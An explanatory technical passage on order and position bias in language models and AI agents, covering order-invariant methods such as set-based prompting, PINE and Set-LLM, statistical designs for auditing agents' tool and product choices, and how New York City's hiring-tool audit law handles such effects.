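A transformer gets the order of its input from each token's position number and from causal attention, which gives each token access only to earlier ones. Set-based prompting, described in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024), removes both kinds of information about the order of a chosen list and leaves the rest of the text in order.

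Suppose the question, the two options and the word "Answer:" are one token each.

| Token | Usual position | Usually has access to | Position in set-based prompting | Has access to in set-based prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | itself | 1 | itself |
| heat | 2 | question, itself | 2 | question, itself |
| light | 3 | question, heat, itself | 2 | question, itself |
| Answer: | 4 | everything | 3 | everything |

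If "heat" and "light" swap places in an ordinary prompt, their position numbers also swap, and "heat" can now attend to "light". In set-based prompting, both words stay at position 2 and can attend to the same tokens as before, so the swap doesn't change how the model represents either word. At "Answer:", the model combines the information from all the tokens in a weighted sum, which is the same in any order.

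The words inside a longer option keep their order. A three-word option would have positions 2, 3 and 4, and the text after the list continues from the end of the longest option.

Blocking access between options also lets the model tell which words belong to the same option. When position numbers restart with each option, the lists "steel is heavy, cork is light" and "steel is light, cork is heavy" contain the same words at the same positions. If every word had access to all the others, the model couldn't tell which material was heavy. Egressy and Stühmer (2025) use a similar example in *Set-LLM* to explain why shared position numbers are not enough.

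Lettering the options by their place in the list would reintroduce order, so McIlroy-Young and colleagues left the letters out and took the option whose text had the highest probability as the model's answer. Numbering the options raised accuracy on part of MMLU but removed the guarantee that order would not affect the answer.

Without retraining, each model's accuracy usually stayed within the range it reached with ordinary prompts in different orders. On MMLU, Llama 2 models did about as well as they did in a typical order or better, but Llama 3 did only as well as in its worst order.

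### Why exact invariance can cost accuracy

One reason for such losses is that the model processes each option without access to the ones before it, which could help it judge how they differ. Blocking this access also reduces total computation. The prompt is also unlike the ordered text used in training, where several tokens never share a position.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that the lost information matters. Its method, PINE, lets the options access each other symmetrically. When the model processes an option, PINE treats that option as the last and orders the others by relevance, with the most relevant nearest to it. PINE computes relevance from the model's attention without position information, so the original order has no influence.

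The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on RewardBench, which asks for the better of two answers. The table shows its accuracy without retraining.

| Method | All questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, random order | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Access between answers blocked, usual positions | 61.9% | 55.9% |
| Access between answers blocked, shared positions | 61.7% | 56.5% |
| Both orders, combined | 65.9% | 69.0% |
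| PINE | 66.7% | 73.4% |

Blocking access caused nearly all of the loss here, and sharing position numbers made little further difference. PINE improved accuracy, most of all on reasoning questions. With two answers, it took about twice as long as an ordinary prompt, or roughly as long as asking in both orders. With 20 documents, it took about eight times as long as an ordinary prompt and was 2.0 points less accurate.

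Unfamiliarity with the set format also matters, because training on it helps. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in that format. The model's accuracy in the format rose on those questions and on two tests it had not trained on, while its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

The result depended on the training objective. Accuracy fell when training only raised the probability of the correct answer. It rose when training used this loss instead:

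loss = max(0, m − (p − n))

Here p is the average log probability per token of the correct answer, n is the same average for the most probable wrong answer, and m is a chosen margin. The loss reaches zero only when p exceeds n by at least m, so the model also has to learn to make close competitors less likely.

Set-LLM retrains the model and changes which parts of the prompt can attend to each other. The options can't attend to one another directly, but the question and each option can attend to each other. Over several layers, information can therefore pass between options through the question without revealing their order.

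Egressy and Stühmer compared Set-LLM with ordinary models after training both in the same way, first on about 10,000 general instructions and then on the training questions for each test. The table shows accuracy on school science questions with four options.

| Base model | Ordinary model, average over orders | Ordinary model, correct in every order | Ordinary model, vote over 24 orders | Set-LLM, any order |
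|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6% | 21.9% | 57.2% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 56.3% | 26.9% | 60.2% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2% | 53.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5% | 64.3% | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 64.5% | 85.3% | 84.1% |

Set-LLM's accuracy roughly matched or exceeded the ordinary model's average across orders, so invariance did not visibly reduce accuracy. Voting did slightly better for the three larger models, but it takes 24 runs per question instead of one.

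The general instructions raised the accuracy of the Set-LLM version of Gemma 2B by 7.3 points and that of the ordinary version by 1.1 points, which fits the idea that a modified model needs practice with its new input format. Set-LLM's benefit also carried over to tests it wasn't trained on. When researchers trained Gemma 2B on one of four tests and evaluated it on the other three, Set-LLM did better than both the ordinary model and voting in 10 of 12 cases.

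In practice, the guarantee also depends on precise arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Over many layers, these differences can accumulate and change an answer. Egressy and Stühmer saw no changes when they ran the models with 32-bit numbers, but this is slower than using the 16-bit numbers they used in training.

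### Both approaches on one small model

Laya allows a direct comparison of training and architecture. Its code includes an unused "parallel layout" that, like set-based prompting, starts every option at the same position and prevents the options from accessing one another. The Intel researchers retrained Laya with this layout on the same 2,818 questions. The flip rate over all 951 test questions was 0.5%, compared with 7.2% for shuffled training alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 86.0% and 86.3%.

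They also ran three of the test sets on Gemma 4 31B, an ordinary language model from Google. The table shows for how many questions the answer flipped.

| Test | Questions | Options | Laya | Shuffled training | Parallel layout | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hardware fault | 82 | 5 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Customer's sentiment | 106 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Department for a ticket | 58 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

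On the hardware questions, the flip rates are 31.7% for Laya, 2.4% after shuffled training, 0% with the parallel layout and 2.4% for Gemma. The last three rates are clearly lower than Laya's, but they are too close to one another to rank on only 82 questions. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 8.5% when two questions flip, and about 4% when none do.

On the other two tests, Laya flipped so rarely that there was little to improve.

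Part of the improvement on hardware questions also comes from higher accuracy. Retraining raised Laya's accuracy on these questions from 62% to 97%, and a model that averages 97% over five orders can change its answer on at most about 15% of questions. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote both the training and test questions, so Maya may do less well on questions written by people.

The few remaining flips with the parallel layout are surprising, since its design should rule them out. Rounding is a possible cause, but the paper doesn't test this.

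### What remains when the options are identical

Neither approach gives a model a reason to choose one of two identical items over the other. The Intel researchers tested this by giving 12 options the same description and assigning their names to positions at random. Laya gave the most likely position 4.9 times the probability of the least likely. The ratio fell to 2.2 after shuffled training and to 1.2 with the parallel layout. Retraining without shuffling lowered it to 1.4, so the model trained with shuffling had the stronger position preference when the descriptions were identical, even though it flipped less often on real questions. Training on questions with a clear answer may do little to control how a model chooses between equally good options.

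The parallel layout also left a preference for certain names, which a reordering test wouldn't reveal.

If the two options also have the same name, an exactly invariant model must give them the same score. Unless the developer has chosen a tie-breaking rule, the surrounding software may then take the first option, so order would still decide the outcome.

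## How can a deployed agent be audited for ordering artifacts?

An auditor can show the agent identical items many times and count how often it picks each position. With eight positions, about 170 trials are usually enough to detect that the agent picks one of them 20% of the time instead of 12.5%. Further tests can show whether the agent will choose a clearly worse item because of its position, and whether the results hold in the interface and languages that people use. New York City requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools, but that audit compares groups of applicants and doesn't have to test order.

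### Listing the arbitrary orders

One task can involve several lists. An agent emailing a customer may read search results to find the address, choose a document to attach and then choose among several email tools. For each list, the auditor should note what determines the order, whether the order reflects merit, and whether the operator could shuffle it. The same checks apply to applicants in an employer's queue, cars in a driving policy's input slots and assets in a trading network.

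Tool lists are easy to overlook because users rarely see them. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The model receives each tool's name, description and list of inputs, but not its code. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, searched the records of 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 email-sending tools named "send_email". An agent with access to two of these has to choose between them, and one will be listed first.

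### Testing identical items

When an agent chooses between identical items, a preference for one position can't reflect merit. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave GPT-4.1 two copies of the same tool. It used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. It used at least one copy correctly in 81.0%, so the second was the only one it used correctly in 0.8%. When it used the second copy correctly, it had usually called the first as well.

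Newer models show similar preferences. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) found that two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, picked the first of two identical listings about 86% of the time, 72 percentage points more often than the second. Li, Qiao and Gao tested five models from different companies, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, each model picked the first one in 92 to 100% of trials.

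With longer lists, it helps to measure preferences for positions and for particular tools separately. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models lists of five interchangeable tools, presenting each list in every rotation. They then calculated what share of the choices would have to move for every position to get 20%. This share ranged from 17% for Qwen3-235B to 50% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The same calculation for tools gave 25 to 37%.

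Blankenstein and colleagues also average the two figures into one score, which hides how much position contributes. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-4.1 mini have the same combined score, but position accounts for more of DeepSeek's, so shuffling the list would help more with DeepSeek.

When a test uses identical items, swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged, so a model that always gives its most probable answer will repeat itself. The auditor has to vary something else, such as the request. Li, Qiao and Gao used 50 different requests for each task, which they generated with GPT-5.6 and then checked.

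### How many trials?

The number of trials depends on how large a preference the audit should be able to detect. Let p₀ be a slot's fair share and p₁ the share that the auditor wants to notice. The usual approximation is

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive 5% of the time when the agent has no preference. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a preference that exists, at 80%. For eight slots, p₀ is 0.125. With p₁ = 0.20, the formula gives (0.648 + 0.337)² / 0.075², or about 172 trials.

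That is enough for one slot chosen in advance. An auditor who tests all eight slots at the 5% level has roughly a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the auditor tests each slot at the 0.625% level. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 2.73.

| Slot's true share | Trials to test one slot | Trials to test all eight |
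|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,440 | 2,320 |
| 20% | 172 | 274 |
| 30% | 35 | 55 |

Holm's correction, which Wang uses, protects against false alarms as well as Bonferroni's does and misses fewer real effects. It starts with the smallest p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the agent had no preference. With eight tests, the auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.007 and 0.02. The first two pass, because 0.05/8 is 0.00625 and 0.05/7 is 0.00714, and the third fails, because 0.05/6 is 0.00833. The second would have failed under Bonferroni's correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/8.

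These numbers assume that the trials are independent. A thousand trials based on ten requests provide less information than a thousand trials based on different requests, because the agent may treat similar prompts alike. In one of Wang's experiments, on sales language in tool descriptions, the interval for the estimated effect was 31 to 35 points when every trial counted as independent. It widened to 24 to 40 points after allowing for the small number of task types.

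An auditor who finds no effect should report the smallest effect the audit could have detected. Wang calculates this as 2.8 times the standard error. With 50 trials and eight slots, the standard error of a slot's share is about 4.7 percentage points, so the auditor would probably miss any preference smaller than 13 points, even one that gave a slot almost twice its fair share.

### Adding a better item

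The next test is to make one item clearly better and put it in each position in turn. Li, Qiao and Gao did this with two email tools, only one of which could send a copy to a second person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the five models picked the first tool in 81 to 100% of trials. When the request did mention one, all five models picked the tool that could send it in every valid trial, even when that tool was listed second. So a model that almost always picks the first tool when either would work can still pick the right one when only one meets the request.

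However, when the researchers also renamed the capable tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id", three of the five models chose that tool in only 53 to 67% of trials. The new name may have suggested that the tool needed an ID number instead of an email address. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of advantage, and several sizes of each.

An auditor should keep the results from different orders separate. In one of Wang's tasks, an agent had to choose between a tool with a 5-megabyte limit and one with a 2-gigabyte limit to handle a 300-megabyte file. GPT-5.4-nano chose the tool that was too small half of the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always took the first tool would also be wrong half of the time, as would one that chose at random. To distinguish these behaviors, the auditor can count the pairs in which the agent picks the better tool in both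 orders, in neither, or in only one. Apart from random variation, the pairs in the last group are those in which the order of the tools outweighed their merits.

### Separating labels and testing the real interface

In their basic setup, Faghih and colleagues gave the two tools names ending in 1 and 2. If the first copy always had the 1, some of GPT-4.1's preference could be for the number rather than the position. Li, Qiao and Gao avoided this by giving each tool a random two-letter ending. With eight identical items, an auditor can completely separate the effects of label and position by rotating the labels over eight lists, so that every label appears once in every position.

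The auditor should then repeat the tests in the interface that the agent uses, rather than rely on published results for the underlying model, because small differences in setup can change even the direction of a preference. In one of Wang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. In Li, Qiao and Gao's test with two order-placing tools, it picked the first every time when the tools differed only in name or only in description. The two studies used different tasks and settings, and neither shows which difference reversed the preference.

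Language and reasoning settings also matter, as the large gap in GPT-5.2's Chinese test scores showed. Testing every combination of three interfaces, four languages and two reasoning settings would mean 24 tests, or about 6,600 trials at 274 each, before any correction for multiple testing. It makes sense to start with the most widely used combinations.

An auditor who tries many combinations can also find a striking result by chance. Wang guarded against this by fixing the main hypotheses and analysis in advance, and by holding back three types of task and testing the models on them only after the analysis was final. An auditor can do the same by setting aside some of the lists for a final check.

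### Two tests for control policies

For a policy that controls a car or a portfolio, the auditor can reorder the inputs after training or renumber the items before training, but these two tests measure different things.

To test whether a trained policy depends on input order, an auditor can swap interchangeable items, such as two surrounding cars, in recorded situations and compare the resulting actions. If the policy returns one output per item, the auditor must restore the outputs to their original order before comparing them. The auditor should report both how often the actions change and by how much, since a slight change in braking matters less than a swerve. The auditor should also record which input position the policy favors and, if the policy controls a team, check that its members still act differently where the task requires it.

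An auditor can test whether the arbitrary numbering of items affects the result by renumbering them and training the agent again. Because training is also random, the auditor needs to compare two groups of runs. One group keeps the numbering fixed and varies the random seed, and the other keeps the seed fixed and varies the numbering. If the results vary more in the second group, numbering causes more variation than the seed does. If they vary equally, numbering matters about as much as the seed, which can still be a large effect.

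This comparison requires many runs, because estimates of spread are imprecise. If the results are roughly normally distributed, ten runs in each group can establish a difference only when one standard deviation is about twice the other. With 20 runs the ratio has to be about 1.6, and with 50 about 1.3. In the experiment with Canadian stocks, the standard deviations for one network were 5 points across numberings and 4 across seeds. A difference of that size would need about 80 runs of each kind to be significant.

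The same runs can reveal a preference for a slot. If the numbering is random, each asset is equally likely to occupy each slot, so every slot should get the same average share of the money over many runs. If one slot keeps getting more, its advantage doesn't come from the assets.

A network such as WaveCorr can perform well when its inputs are renumbered before training and still depend on which slot each input occupies afterwards. The renumbering test matters most to someone about to train a network, and the reordering test to someone whose data supplier might rearrange the columns.

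### The cause, and lists that nobody tested

An audit that only observes choices can't show why an agent favours a position. Suppose an agent always picks the first of two identical tools. The model may rate whichever tool comes first more highly, or it may rate both equally and the surrounding software may pick the first when there is a tie. Both causes produce the same choices, but correcting the model's bias might require running it on several orderings or retraining it, while a programmer could fix the software by changing the tie-breaking rule.

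Nor does an audit show how the agent will behave with lists unlike those in the test. Wang measured how much more often GPT-5.4-nano picked a tool when it came first than when it came second, and the result depended heavily on what the listings said:

| Two tools | Advantage of coming first (points) |
|---|---|
| Identical listings | +72 |
| Equivalent listings without sales language | +47 |
| One tool doesn't cover the region or language needed | 0 |
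| One tool has a numeric limit that is too small, but its description praises it | −71 |

An auditor who had tested only identical listings would have predicted the wrong direction for the gap in the last row. Showing the limits as separate fields, without the praise, narrowed that gap from −71 points to −20.

Position bias can also be weaker in long lists of a different kind. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), language models and people chose from 48 titles in random order. Position bias was low for most of the models and higher for the people, which is probably the opposite of what the results for pairs of tools alone would lead one to expect.

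### Auditing again after an update

An agent's preferences can change whenever its provider updates the model. While Allouah and colleagues were testing shopping agents in 2025, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers repeated part of their experiment and found that the new version favored the top row of the page, whereas the preview had favored the bottom row. The coefficient for the top row rose from −0.071 to 0.586. If all the products were identical, this change would raise the top row's share of choices from 48% to 64%.

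The old preference was so weak that the update mainly created a new one. An earlier audit would have found the rows nearly equal, which is still a problem for anyone relying on it. The update also changed which products sold, although the products were the same. The most popular office lamp switched from one brand to another, and one fitness watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share.

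A model's preferences can also shift while its name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues ran their main experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had not changed significantly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown. Its coefficients imply that the row's share of choices among identical products rose from about 59% to 66%.

An operator should therefore repeat the audit after every change of model, instructions or page layout, and occasionally when nothing seems to have changed. Comparing two audits takes more trials than comparing one audit with a fixed share, because both results are uncertain. Detecting a rise in a slot's share from 12.5% to 20% takes about 380 trials per audit.

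Allouah and colleagues propose that developers or independent evaluators publish the results as "choice profiles". A choice profile would describe how an agent responds to position, price, ratings and labels such as "Sponsored", measured on standard web pages or data lists. Rankings of AI models usually count the tasks each one completes correctly, but most purchases have no single correct answer. Shoppers could use the profiles to choose an agent, and platforms could use them to see what changed between releases. A laboratory could include one in its system card, the document it publishes about a new model's tests and risks.

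A useful profile would have to state the model version, date, interface, language and reasoning setting. It should also include the flip rate, which average preferences don't show. Sellers could use published preferences to target the agent. A platform can make position preferences harder to exploit by shuffling the page, but shuffling doesn't stop sellers from wording their descriptions to suit the agent.

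### What New York City's audits require

Existing audit rules can be far from testing for order effects, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows. The law covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require public bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it.

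DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that the law requires an independent auditor to examine the tool every year and the employer to publish a summary. At a minimum, the audit calculates how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the main statistic, the impact ratio. For selections, this is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Neither document addresses whether the results change when the same applicants appear in a different order.

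The impact ratio can miss a large order effect. Suppose a tool selects 60% of the applicants in the first half of a list and 20% of those in the second half, regardless of merit. If men and women are spread evenly over the list, the tool selects 40% of each, and the impact ratio is 1.0, which means no disparity. If instead 70% of the men but only 30% of the women are in the first half, it selects 48% of the men and 32% of the women, for a ratio of 0.67. The audit would then show a difference between the groups, but not that the order of the list caused it.

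Another obstacle is that auditors normally have to use records of the tool's real decisions, which typically show each applicant in only one order. If the employer listed applicants by time of application, the auditor can't easily tell whether early applicants did well because of their position or because they were better. Test data would solve this, but the rules let auditors substitute it only when there are too few real records.

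The law also doesn't require employers to act on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. Enforcement may be improving, though. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities.

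Enforcing the current rules more strictly would lead to more audits of the same kind. But those rules set only a minimum, so an employer can already ask its auditor to rerun the tool with the same applicants in reverse order and count how many decisions change.
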